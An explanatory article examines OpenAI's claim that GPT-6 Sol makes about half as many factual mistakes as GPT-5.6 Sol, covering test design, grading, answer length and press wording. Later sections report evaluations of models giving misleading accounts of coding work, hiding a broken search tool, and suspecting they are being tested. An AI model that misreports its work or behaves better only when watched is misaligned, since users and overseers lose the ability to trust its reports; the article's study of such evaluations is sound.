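# OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol

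## What did OpenAI announce, and what exactly did it say about mistakes?

OpenAI, the company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, released two large language models on 22 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The same day, the news site Newsroom America reported OpenAI's claim that Sol makes "about half as many mistakes as its predecessor", GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July (*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, 2026). The figure comes from an internal OpenAI test that uses real conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users had flagged a mistake.

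*GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two other claims that OpenAI made alongside this one. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol approaches the reliability of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, for less money, and that Luna, at its higher effort levels, matches GPT-5.6 Sol at about one-hundredth of the cost. All three claims compare one OpenAI model with another on OpenAI's own test. The press reports of them don't give any model's error rate.

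OpenAI makes the claim in the "Factuality" section of *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. In the opening paragraphs, it gives a general explanation for the gains, saying that it trained the two models with methods similar to those it had used for Astra and that factuality was among the strengths that carried over.

### What a mistake is here

The "mistakes" in OpenAI's claim are factual errors, meaning false statements in a model's answer, such as a wrong date, a wrong dose or a court ruling that never happened. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, based on patterns in the text it was trained on, so its answers can be fluent but false. In *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), an August post about an update to the older model, OpenAI gave some idea of where these errors tend to occur, singling out answers that depend on dates, numbers, sources,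 rules or assumptions.

OpenAI's claim of half as many mistakes does not cover failures at a task, such as writing a program that crashes or filling in the wrong column of a spreadsheet. These are mistakes in the everyday sense, but OpenAI measures them with other benchmarks.

A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a "hallucination". Testers define and count hallucinations in different ways, and OpenAI itself uses the word for more than one thing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its top model, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". This benchmark seems to measure false statements a model makes about itself, such as that it can open a file it has no access to, rather than false statements about the world. The post lists it among the alignment results, and the ratio of the two rates fits the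 post's statement that Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on tests for misleading claims about coding work, such as saying a task is finished when it isn't. These results are separate from the claim about mistakes, though the two are easy to confuse. Pogorelec notes that OpenAI chose difficult situations for these tests, including tasks meant to draw out dishonesty, so the results are not failure rates for ordinary use.

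The word "mistakes" is also ambiguous. Half as many could mean half as many false statements, or half as many answers that contain a false statement. OpenAI was more exact in August, when it said that it was counting whole responses. By that count, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers containing any factual error than an older ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant. That figure came from a different internal test, of financial, medical and legal questions, so multiplying the two reductions would not show how GPT-6 Sol compares with GPT-5.5 Instant.

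The effort level controls how much current OpenAI models work through a problem before they answer. The developer notes in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, list the settings for that series as none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. In August, ChatGPT's paying users got a simpler version, a slider for how much thought goes into each answer. More effort generally means more computation, and so a higher bill for developers who pay by the amount of text.

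OpenAI tied Luna's result to "higher effort levels", so users who run Luna at a low setting shouldn't expect it to match GPT-5.6 Sol. The press accounts include no such condition for the claim that GPT-6 Sol makes half as many mistakes.

### Where Sol sits in OpenAI's range

Sol was the best of the three models in the GPT-5.6 series, which also included Terra and Luna. When OpenAI previewed the series in June, it called Sol "our strongest model yet". The best model in the GPT-6 series is Astra. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol followed nineteen days later as the mid-priced option. GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore "its predecessor" in name, but the comparison is between a former flagship and a model that OpenAI sells as its second tier. If the figure holds up, halving the errors is more impressive than it would be between two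 flagships.

GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens through OpenAI's API, which developers use to build its models into their own software. Tokens are the word fragments OpenAI uses to measure text. The new rates are half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that they are permanent, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (Franzen, 2026).

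| Model | Release in 2026 | Place in its series | API price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | top | $4 / $20 in September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | top | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | middle | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | cheapest | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | middle | $2 / $10 |

Token prices explain only part of the hundredfold saving that OpenAI reported for Luna, because GPT-5.6 Sol cost only forty times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna, for both input and output. Luna may also have used fewer tokens per answer, roughly two-fifths as many, which would be notable for a model running at high effort. Or OpenAI may have calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at the full rate instead of the promotional one. Either could explain the rest of the saving, as could a combination of the two. OpenAI measured the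 saving on its own test, so developers with other questions and settings may see a different one.

Sol costs a fifth as much per token as Astra. OpenAI said that Sol approaches Astra's reliability, but did not say that the two are equally reliable.

### Who could use the model, and when

On the first day, OpenAI began rolling out Sol and Luna to ChatGPT subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. They could use the models in ChatGPT Work, which is meant for professional tasks, and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI phased the rollout to keep the service stable, so some subscribers had to wait. Developers could call both models through the API. People on the Free and Go plans could use Luna in the desktop app but did not get Sol. Pogorelec reported the next day that neither model was yet available in Chat, the ordinary conversation window.

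On 22 September, normal chats in ChatGPT still used a GPT-5.6 model, so people who read that the new model made half as many mistakes could not try it there. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service. On 6 August OpenAI had put an updated version into Chat, tuned to be more reliable with facts, while Work and Codex kept the older one. Plus and Pro subscribers using Chat therefore probably had a better model than the one in OpenAI's comparison. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the update's system card (OpenAI's report on a model's safety and reliability tests), calls the two the July version and the August version.

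In a footnote to the Astra launch post, OpenAI says that "GPT-5.6 Sol" in that post means the version in the API, Codex and Work, and that the one in Chat is "slightly different". If OpenAI used the name the same way nineteen days later, it compared GPT-6 Sol with the July version. That would be the natural comparison for customers in Work, Codex and the API, who were replacing the July model. For people in Chat, it would overstate the improvement by however much the August update had already reduced mistakes.

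OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, seven days after launching GPT-6 Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) covered the release that day. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as "an upgrade to GPT-6 Sol" at the same standard price. The post's illustration of the range has cards for Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Luna, but no longer has one for GPT-6 Sol. The post also has its own section on factuality, and the 22 September claim of half as many mistakes does not automatically apply to GPT-6.1 Sol.

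On 7 October OpenAI published another system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), subtitled "October 2026 update". It very likely marks the two models' arrival in Chat. OpenAI had also published a new card in August for the versions in Chat, and the October card covers topics that matter more in open conversation than in a coding tool, including mental health and answers to users under 18. If OpenAI followed the August pattern exactly, the Sol in Chat was a retuned version, not quite the model it had tested for its September claim. The October card also has a section called "Performance in Cases Flagged by Users", directly after "Hallucinations", so OpenAI kept using flagged conversations to measure factual reliability after the launch.

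The claim therefore applied most directly to paying subscribers who used Work or Codex, and to developers on the API, mostly for a single week. This is a smaller group than the billion people who, by OpenAI's August count, use ChatGPT each week.

### How the press worded it

News outlets repeated the claim quickly, with small differences. The Newsroom America summary kept all the qualifications: the evaluation was internal, it used conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, the figure was "about half", and the claim was OpenAI's. Pogorelec, writing for the security site Help Net Security, also described the flagged conversations and kept the "about". But the sentence giving the result states as fact that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes, so readers have to infer from the preceding lines that this is OpenAI's claim.

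Android Authority's *ChatGPT's new GPT-6 Sol and Luna models are faster, better* (Gangwar, 2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol as the predecessor and credited "internal test data", which tells the reader that the number is OpenAI's own. However, it dropped the word "about" and didn't mention that the test covered a selected set of conversations in which someone had already flagged an error. The claim therefore reads as if it applied to everything Sol writes.

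Gangwar also wrote that both new models make noticeably fewer mistakes than their predecessors. The other two accounts compare the new Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol, not with GPT-5.6 Luna. Gangwar's claim about Luna is still reasonable, because GPT-5.6 Luna made somewhat more errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's August test. A new Luna that equals GPT-5.6 Sol should therefore also make fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, at least at high effort.

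VentureBeat's coverage focused on cost. Franzen opened with the halved prices and wrote in general terms that both models improve on their 5.6 predecessors on benchmarks but remain less powerful than Astra. The saving was the more immediate news for VentureBeat's business readers, who could check it against a public price list but could not check the claim about mistakes, which is based on OpenAI's own conversation data.

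## How does OpenAI's test count mistakes?

OpenAI's test counts an answer as one failure whether it contains one false statement or ten. OpenAI calls the share of failed answers the "response-level hallucination rate" and defines it in the "Hallucinations" section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), to which it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the day of their release. The claim of half as many mistakes therefore most likely means that GPT-6 Sol gave about half as many answers containing a false statement as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The number of individual false statements may have fallen by more than half or by less.

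OpenAI also measures how often a model repeats the error that a user had flagged. This repeat rate doesn't include other errors in the new answer. For example, if a user had flagged a false publication date for a novel, and the model now gives the right date but names the wrong publisher, the answer counts as a mistake in the response-level rate but not in the repeat rate.

OpenAI describes the method in three sentences of the card. Some steps follow from those sentences, others can be partly inferred from OpenAI's earlier tests, and a few remain unknown.

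### From a complaint to a test question

The flagged conversations come from users of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI chose them to capture cases where models are especially likely to hallucinate, and it says it expects error rates on them to be much higher than in everyday use.

OpenAI does not explain in the card what counted as flagging an answer. Users can press ChatGPT's thumbs-down button, and they also complain in the chat, by typing that a date is wrong or that a book doesn't exist. These two kinds of feedback would probably identify different conversations. Button presses are easy to count, but many annoyed users will never press the button. More people complain in the chat, where a person or program has to find the complaints and decide which are about facts.

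A flag is also only one person's opinion. A pharmacist who reports a wrong dose is probably right, but someone else might report a true statement because it contradicts an article they half remember. OpenAI doesn't mention checking the flags before using them. Unchecked flags would mainly distort the repeat rate, because repeating a correct statement that had been flagged would count as a mistake. They would distort the response-level rate less, as long as the grader judges each new answer without relying on the flag.

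Users can only flag errors they notice, so if ChatGPT invents a citation and nobody looks it up, the conversation never enters the test. The collection therefore probably leans towards errors that are easy to spot or that concern something the user already knew well. The response-level rate partly makes up for this, because it also includes errors in the new answer that no user flagged.

The card doesn't name the "prior models" it refers to. If GPT-5.6 Sol is one of them, the comparison would be biased against it, since some conversations would have been chosen because it failed in them. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 already had a section on cases flagged by users. That model had barely reached the public by then, so the conversations behind the July results must have come mostly from older models. OpenAI may have added newer conversations by September.

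De-identifying a conversation usually means deleting or replacing names, addresses, account numbers and other details that could identify a person. OpenAI doesn't describe how it did this. These changes don't matter for a question about the boiling point of ethanol, but they could alter the correct answer to a question about a user's own tenancy agreement or medical history, or leave too little information to answer it. Other researchers can't run the same test on the same conversations, because OpenAI can't simply publish them without compromising users' privacy, even with the names removed.

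### How the models answer

OpenAI does not spell out how it tests whether a new model repeats an old error, but it probably cuts the conversation off just before the flagged answer and has the new model write the next reply. This puts the new model in the same position as the one that made the error. It also removes the user's complaint, which would reveal the error.

In a long conversation, the model under test would then also see earlier replies that a different model wrote, and those replies may contain errors. A model that built on the errors instead of correcting them would fail. The test would therefore measure how readily a model contradicts the earlier conversation, as well as its knowledge of the facts. If OpenAI used only the user's last question, it would avoid this problem, but some questions would not make sense without the earlier conversation.

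GPT-5.6 Sol presumably answered the same conversations from scratch, because OpenAI compares the models at different speed and reasoning settings, which it couldn't do with an older model's original replies to users. It's less clear which version of GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI tested. The footnote in the Astra launch post points to the July version, but OpenAI notes in the card that comparison values for older models "may reflect later versions of those models". If OpenAI tested the August version, which it had already tuned for factual reliability, halving the errors would be a larger achievement.

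OpenAI does not say in the card's account of the test whether the models could search the web. If they could, a low error rate could come from choosing better sources and reading them more carefully. If not, the models had to rely on what they learned in training and on their readiness to admit that they don't know. Questions about current office-holders, prices or laws would be especially hard without search. The correct answers to these questions also change, so an answer that was wrong when the user flagged it may have become right by the time of the test, or the reverse.

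OpenAI found the largest gains at "very low latency and reasoning settings", where a model replies almost at once. Web searches take time, so better searching probably doesn't explain the gains there, though it could have helped at higher settings.

The test setup may also differ from ChatGPT's. For the results in its Astra launch post, OpenAI used either its research environment or the API. It cautions that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly because ChatGPT has different tools and a different system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user types anything). If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol the same way, the results are a better measure of the model itself than of ChatGPT.

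### Who decides that an answer is wrong

OpenAI does not identify the grader in the card. It could be a team of people, another language model, or a model whose verdicts people spot-check.

Another language model most likely checks the answers for mistakes. OpenAI used an AI grader with web access for GPT-5.2, an earlier model, according to the news site Aigazine. Each model writes a fresh set of answers at each effort level, and human fact-checkers would need a long time to check every factual statement in them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol only nineteen days after Astra.

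AI graders make errors too, and the effect on the comparison depends on the kind of error. If a grader misses the same share of bad answers from both models, the ratio between their error rates doesn't change. If it wrongly fails the same share of good answers from both, an improvement looks smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of the old model's answers and 20% of the new model's really contain an error. A grader that misses a quarter of the bad answers would report 30% and 15%, which is still a halving. A grader that catches every bad answer but also fails one good answer in ten would report 46% and 28%, a cut of 39%.

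The grading could also be biased towards one of the models. If the grader was trained on much the same data as GPT-6 Sol, it might miss some of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Web access would reduce this risk, because the grader could check statements against sources. Outsiders don't know which grader OpenAI used, so they can't tell whether this bias exists or estimate how large it is.

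OpenAI's written account also omits the number of conversations. A measured error rate of 40% would have a margin of error, from chance alone, of about seven percentage points either way with 200 conversations and less than one and a half points with 5,000.

### One false statement or ten

OpenAI has sometimes counted individual claims instead of whole answers. In May, The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged, which OpenAI gave as a reduction in inaccurate claims. For a claim-level measure like this, a grader splits each answer into separate factual statements and counts the false ones. OpenAI may have returned to this measure for the GPT-6 Sol announcement, but the card published with the announcement defines only the response-level rate and the repeat rate.

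The improvement OpenAI advertises can depend on whether it counts incorrect claims or responses with errors. According to Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% with GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, while the share of responses with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%. The first is a drop of nearly half, and the second is a drop of about a third.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If an answer contains *n* factual statements, each with the same independent chance *p* of being false, the chance that the answer contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 20 statements and a *p* of 5%, about 64% of answers contain an error. Cutting *p* to 2.5% lowers that share only to about 40%, because many of the answers had more than one error. To halve the share, *p* would have to fall to about 1.9%. Real errors are not independent, since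 one false assumption often leads to several false statements, but on difficult questions, halving the number of flawed answers still takes more than halving the errors.

That is true only if the answers stay the same length, and GPT-6 Sol writes much shorter ones. On HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, GPT-6 Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, against 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop of about 45%. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, the average fell from 3,228 characters to 1,573.

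A model that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to fail. In the example above, if the new model makes 11 statements per answer instead of 20, it can halve the failure rate by cutting the chance of error per statement from 5% to about 3.5%, a reduction of less than a third. So a model that is much briefer but only moderately more accurate could truthfully be described as making "half as many mistakes".

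We don't know whether GPT-6 Sol's answers were also shorter on the flagged conversations, though a change this large on health questions probably affects other topics too. Shorter answers help a person who wants one fact and would otherwise get three paragraphs of extra material, some of it wrong. But they also leave things out. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench after an adjustment for length, and OpenAI attributes this to answers that covered fewer of the details the graders were looking for.

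Astra's HealthBench answers were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, at 1,760 characters. OpenAI also reports substantially fewer factual errors for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. If answer lengths followed the same pattern in the flagged conversations, shorter answers explain little of Astra's improvement but may explain some of GPT-6 Sol's.

If the model abstains by saying it doesn't know, its answer contains no false statement about the world, so it should also pass under OpenAI's definition. AA-Omniscience, an outside test of factual knowledge, scores abstentions separately for this reason. OpenAI doesn't report how often the models abstained, or whether the grader took marks off for unhelpful answers.

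OpenAI also doesn't mention weighting mistakes by seriousness. An answer would fail if it got a film's release year wrong by one year, just as it would if it gave a lethal dose of a medicine. Halving the number of flawed answers could therefore reduce harm by a lot or only a little, depending on which errors went away.

### The results for each model

OpenAI presents the error rates on the flagged conversations in charts. In the text beside them, it compares the results without giving numbers.

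| Model | Compared with | Factual errors | Repeats of the flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | "substantially fewer" | "significantly less likely" |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | "substantially fewer" in the card, about half in the launch claim | "less likely" |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | "substantially fewer" | "less likely" |

The word "significantly" is missing from the repeat results for Sol and Luna. This may be chance, or the two smaller models may have improved less on the repeat rate than Astra did. "Substantially fewer" fits a halving better than "less likely" does, which is another reason to think the launch claim refers to the response-level rate.

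OpenAI's three launch claims put the models in a rough order. If GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate is set at 100, GPT-6 Luna, which matches GPT-5.6 Sol at higher effort levels, would also be at about 100, and GPT-6 Sol would be at about 50. Astra would be somewhat lower, since OpenAI describes GPT-6 Sol as approaching Astra's reliability. These figures are relative, so they would be the same whether GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 20% of the conversations or 80%. They also assume that OpenAI used comparable settings for all three claims.

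The settings matter because OpenAI reports that all three GPT-6 models improved most when they had very little time to reason. If the gap between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol changes with the effort level, "about half" can't describe every level equally well.

What the figure means for a user depends on the effort level at which the models were tested. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level. If it did the same for GPT-6 Sol, the claim compares the two models at their most accurate, and people who use the faster settings may see errors fall by more than half. If the figure comes from a low setting, a lawyer who runs every question at maximum effort should expect a smaller improvement.

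A gain at low effort is still useful. Many developers choose low settings to save money or answer customers faster, but these settings give a model little chance to catch errors before it replies. If GPT-6 Sol gets more facts right on the first attempt, these developers get more accurate answers without paying for extra reasoning.

### Did the halving last?

After the October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI included the test again in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Sol and the GPT-6.2 models kept or improved on the lower error rate.

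In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026), the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reports that the hallucination rate it measures fell from 60% for GPT-6 Sol to 54% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The firm defines that rate differently from OpenAI, so these figures don't show how GPT-6.1 Sol would do on the flagged conversations. They do make it less likely that the upgrade undid the earlier gains.

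Comparing error rates across cards would be risky even with all the numbers at hand, so it is safest to compare models within the same chart. If OpenAI adds conversations in which its newer models failed, the test gets harder, and an unchanged model will score worse. A new grader could raise or lower the rates. OpenAI cautions against comparing its safety test scores across cards because the data, graders and policies behind them change over time, and the same reasoning applies here.

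The wording could also mislead. Customers would naturally want to know how much better GPT-6.1 Sol was than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. If it made 10% fewer mistakes than GPT-6 Sol, that would sound worse than "half as many", even though it would mean 55% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### False statements about the model's own work

OpenAI also tests whether its models tell the truth about what they have done. The main results for GPT-6 Sol come from two tests, Coding Deception and Broken Search Tool. Both show much larger improvements than the flagged conversations do.

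In the Coding Deception test, a model works on programming tasks and then writes a final message to the user. OpenAI counts how often that message is misleading about the work. For example, the model might say that it ran checks when it didn't, or that a job is still running in the background when nothing is. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote misleading messages nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol. Among the cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna did so more than three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

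Two features of the test push the rates up. OpenAI picked tasks that tend to draw out dishonest reports, and it left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent them. Misleading reports should therefore be less common in Codex than in the test, for both models. The improvement could also be smaller in Codex, since the instructions may already have prevented many of GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading reports.

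In the simpler Broken Search Tool test, OpenAI gives the model a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't acknowledge the problem in its final message. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly sixteen times as often as GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed nearly three times as often as GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI also gives some actual rates for this test in an appendix about a different product. GPT-5.6 Sol left out the problem in 77.8% of cases at maximum effort, and Astra in 1.6%. If the sixteenfold difference comes from the same version of the test, GPT-6 Sol's rate was about 5%.

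A model fails if it invents a search result, but also if it answers from memory and never mentions the search, so the 77.8% is not the share of answers in which GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have searched. Leaving out the search still makes the user worse off, because they may believe that the answer rests on current sources, but it is different from inventing a result.

These ratios are also sensitive to the details of the test. On 3 September OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the Broken Search Tool test was ten times Astra's. In later results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, a ratio of nearly fifty. OpenAI had by then switched to "slightly updated versions" of these tests, which probably explains most of the change. When the better model almost never fails, a few cases can change the ratio a lot.

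GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading coding reports was four times Astra's in early September and nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's later that month. Because the two ratios come from different versions of the test, they don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

### Why "half as many" leaves these results out

The flagged-conversation test checks for factual errors, while the two honesty tests check whether a model is honest about its work. A model can report that its search tool is broken and still give the wrong year for a treaty from memory. If it gives the right year from memory but doesn't report the broken tool, it fails the Broken Search Tool test even though every fact in its answer is correct.

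The tests also use different material. The factuality test uses real questions that caused trouble for users, while the honesty tests use tasks that OpenAI set up or selected to see whether the model would mislead. An eightfold improvement on one and a twofold improvement on the other have no natural combined figure, because any such figure would depend on how many tasks of each kind OpenAI included.

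For some users, the honesty results may matter more than the factual ones. A programmer can often find a wrong fact by running the code. But if the model reports that all tests passed when it never ran them, the programmer may not check for errors.

OpenAI also simulated how GPT-6 Sol would handle a more ordinary sample of work, 50,319 tasks from its own internal use of Codex, and flagged any misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol received low-severity flags on 14.80% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.67%, a reduction of about a quarter. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell the most, though OpenAI gives no separate rates for them in the text. The flags cover many kinds of behaviour, such as ignoring instructions, so the result doesn't contradict the eightfold improvement, but it suggests that everyday coding work changed less than the Coding Deception result alone would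 imply.

GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test on 4.76% of the tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will understate its mistakes. To check for this, OpenAI left out the tasks on which any of its models had shown such signs. On the remaining tasks, serious flags were about 37% less common with GPT-6 Sol than with GPT-5.6 Sol, almost the same as the 36% for all tasks. This check would miss any suspicion that a model didn't put into words.

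Later cards may make it hard to follow the coding result over time. The October card lists a test called Blocker Deception directly before Broken Search Tool, where the September card listed Coding Deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, also includes a test with that name. The name suggests that it tests whether a model admits that an obstacle stopped it. OpenAI may have replaced Coding Deception with a new test, or only renamed and revised it.

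### A hallucination rate that changed within hours

OpenAI's "internal hallucination benchmark" from the Astra launch post probably also belongs with the honesty tests. The history of the benchmark's published rates gives some reason to be cautious about OpenAI's internal ratios in general.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the Astra launch post. The earliest copies from the afternoon of 3 September list rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. OpenAI had changed them to 2% and 9.4%. When Forlini's article appeared the next evening, the original numbers were back.

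Astra is well ahead in both versions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is about three times Astra's in the original and nearly five times Astra's in the version that OpenAI later withdrew. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. OpenAI described the changes as fixes meant to give its best estimate of how the available model performs.

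Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that re-running a test under different conditions can also serve a company's marketing. They criticised the Astra card for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items. OpenAI's written description of the flagged-conversation test doesn't give the number of test items either.

Noise of a few percentage points changes the ratio between two models' error rates most when the rates are low. If the better model fails in 2% to 4% of cases, that noise can turn a threefold difference into a fivefold one. The flagged conversations are difficult by design, so error rates on them are probably much higher, and the same noise would then change the "about half" figure less.

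## How large is the reduction, and from what starting point?

"About half as many mistakes" compares two error rates without giving either. If GPT-5.6 Sol made a factual error in 20% of its answers and GPT-6 Sol in 10%, the share of answers with no factual error would have risen from 80% to 90%. The relative reduction in errors would be 50%, and the absolute reduction would be ten percentage points, or one answer in ten. If the rates were 2% and 1%, the relative reduction would also be 50%, but the absolute reduction would be only one percentage point, or one answer in a hundred.

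### Does half the error mean double the accuracy?

Error and accuracy add up to 100%, so when the error rate falls, accuracy rises by the same number of percentage points. If accuracy starts at 80%, halving the error rate raises it to 90%. Halving the error rate doubles accuracy only if accuracy starts at one third. The technology site ZDNET ran a headline saying that Sol "doubles its accuracy rate", which is impossible from a starting point of 80% because accuracy would have to reach 160%.

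The headline's claim that accuracy doubled is exactly right only if the old model made a factual error in two out of three answers. If the old error rate is *e*, halving it raises accuracy from 1 − *e* to 1 − *e*/2, and the second figure is twice the first only when *e* is two-thirds.

| Old error rate | New error rate | Fall in percentage points | Accuracy, old to new | Accuracy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
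| 2% | 1% | 1 | 98% to 99% | 1.01 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 80% to 90% | 1.13 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | 60% to 80% | 1.33 |
| 67% | 33% | 33 | 33% to 67% | 2 |
| 80% | 40% | 40 | 20% to 60% | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol may have done that badly on the flagged conversations, which OpenAI chose because models tend to fail on them. If so, the headline happens to be right about the test. But most readers would take it to mean that GPT-6 Sol is right twice as often in general, which is impossible if GPT-5.6 Sol got more than half of its ordinary answers right.

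The same result can look small or large depending on which rate a company reports. For example, OpenAI tested Astra against prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a gain of less than four percentage points, while the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a drop of 94%.

Artificial Analysis described the drop in GPT-6.1 Sol's hallucination rate, from 60% to 54%, as six points. Stated as a relative reduction, as in OpenAI's September claim, the same drop would be 10%.

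Both forms are fair, but they matter to different people. Someone who asks ten questions a day and gets an error in 2% of the answers sees about six bad answers a month, and might not notice if that fell to three. With the same reduction, a company that answers a million customer questions a month would send out 10,000 fewer bad answers each month.

"About half" could also reasonably describe a reduction of 45% or 55%. From a starting error rate of 40%, those reductions would leave rates of 22% and 18%.

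### Counting statements or counting answers

The gap between the two counts depends on how long the answers are. If an answer contains *n* statements, each independently false with probability *p*, the chance that it has at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table shows how this chance changes when *p* falls from 5% to 2.5%, and how low *p* would have to go to halve it.

| Statements per answer | Flawed answers at *p* = 5% | Flawed answers at *p* = 2.5% | Reduction | *p* needed to halve flawed answers |
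|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 44% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 22% | 1.2% |

When each answer contains one statement, the share of false statements and the share of answers with an error are the same. When each contains 50, halving the false statements still leaves an error in most answers, and halving the number of answers with errors would require cutting the error rate per statement by about 75%. A user who asks for a date would notice the improvement right away, while one who asks for long reports would still find mistakes in most of them but have fewer to correct.

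OpenAI published both measures when it launched GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It said that, on prompts users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. The formula predicts a gap in this direction for difficult questions.

We can estimate the error rates that OpenAI left out from those two percentages, but only if we assume that errors are independent and that both models made the same number of statements. The formula produces a gap of this size if GPT-5.2 made about one and a half errors per answer, which would put at least one error in nearly 80% of its answers. If GPT-5.6 Sol had started anywhere near that level, halving its errors could have more than doubled its accuracy on the test.

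The figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking show that those assumptions are unreliable. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking made errors in 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses, which fits the formula if each response contains about six claims. With the same number of claims per response and an error rate of 0.8% per claim, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 Thinking would make errors in 4.8% of responses, but the reported share was 5.8%.

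At such low rates, few answers contain more than one error, so the formula explains very little of the difference between the 47% reduction in false claims and the 34% reduction in flawed responses. GPT-5.2 Thinking may have made more claims per response, or its errors may have been spread across more responses. The response figure also counts only major errors, which may have fallen less than minor ones.

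### What shorter answers do to the count

If a model makes ten statements per answer and 5% of its statements are false, about 40% of its answers contain an error. If it makes only five statements per answer and 5% are still false, 23% of its answers contain an error, and the average number of false statements per answer falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25.

GPT-6 Sol's shorter answers may therefore explain part of the September figure. Van Weelie, of the company DataNorth, reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) that the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol also made answers shorter and more direct, so brevity may also explain part of the 68% reduction in flawed responses that OpenAI claimed in August.

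OpenAI corrects for length in its health tests, where long answers have more chances to earn points because graders award them for covering particular details. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives shorter answers a corresponding bonus. It describes no such correction for the flagged conversations, where a long answer has more chances to fail.

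A similar correction for factual errors would be harder to design, because a fixed penalty for short answers would lower a model's score for answering a simple question in one line. It would be simpler to publish the claim-level error rate and the average number of statements next to the response-level rate, so readers could see how much of the improvement came from writing less.

### What difficult questions do to the ratio

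Error rates on the flagged conversations don't carry over to everyday use, and the ratio between the two models' error rates may not either, because it can change with the difficulty of the task. If errors fell from 40% to 20% on the flagged conversations, they might have fallen from 4% to 2% in ordinary chats, but they might also have fallen by a different proportion.

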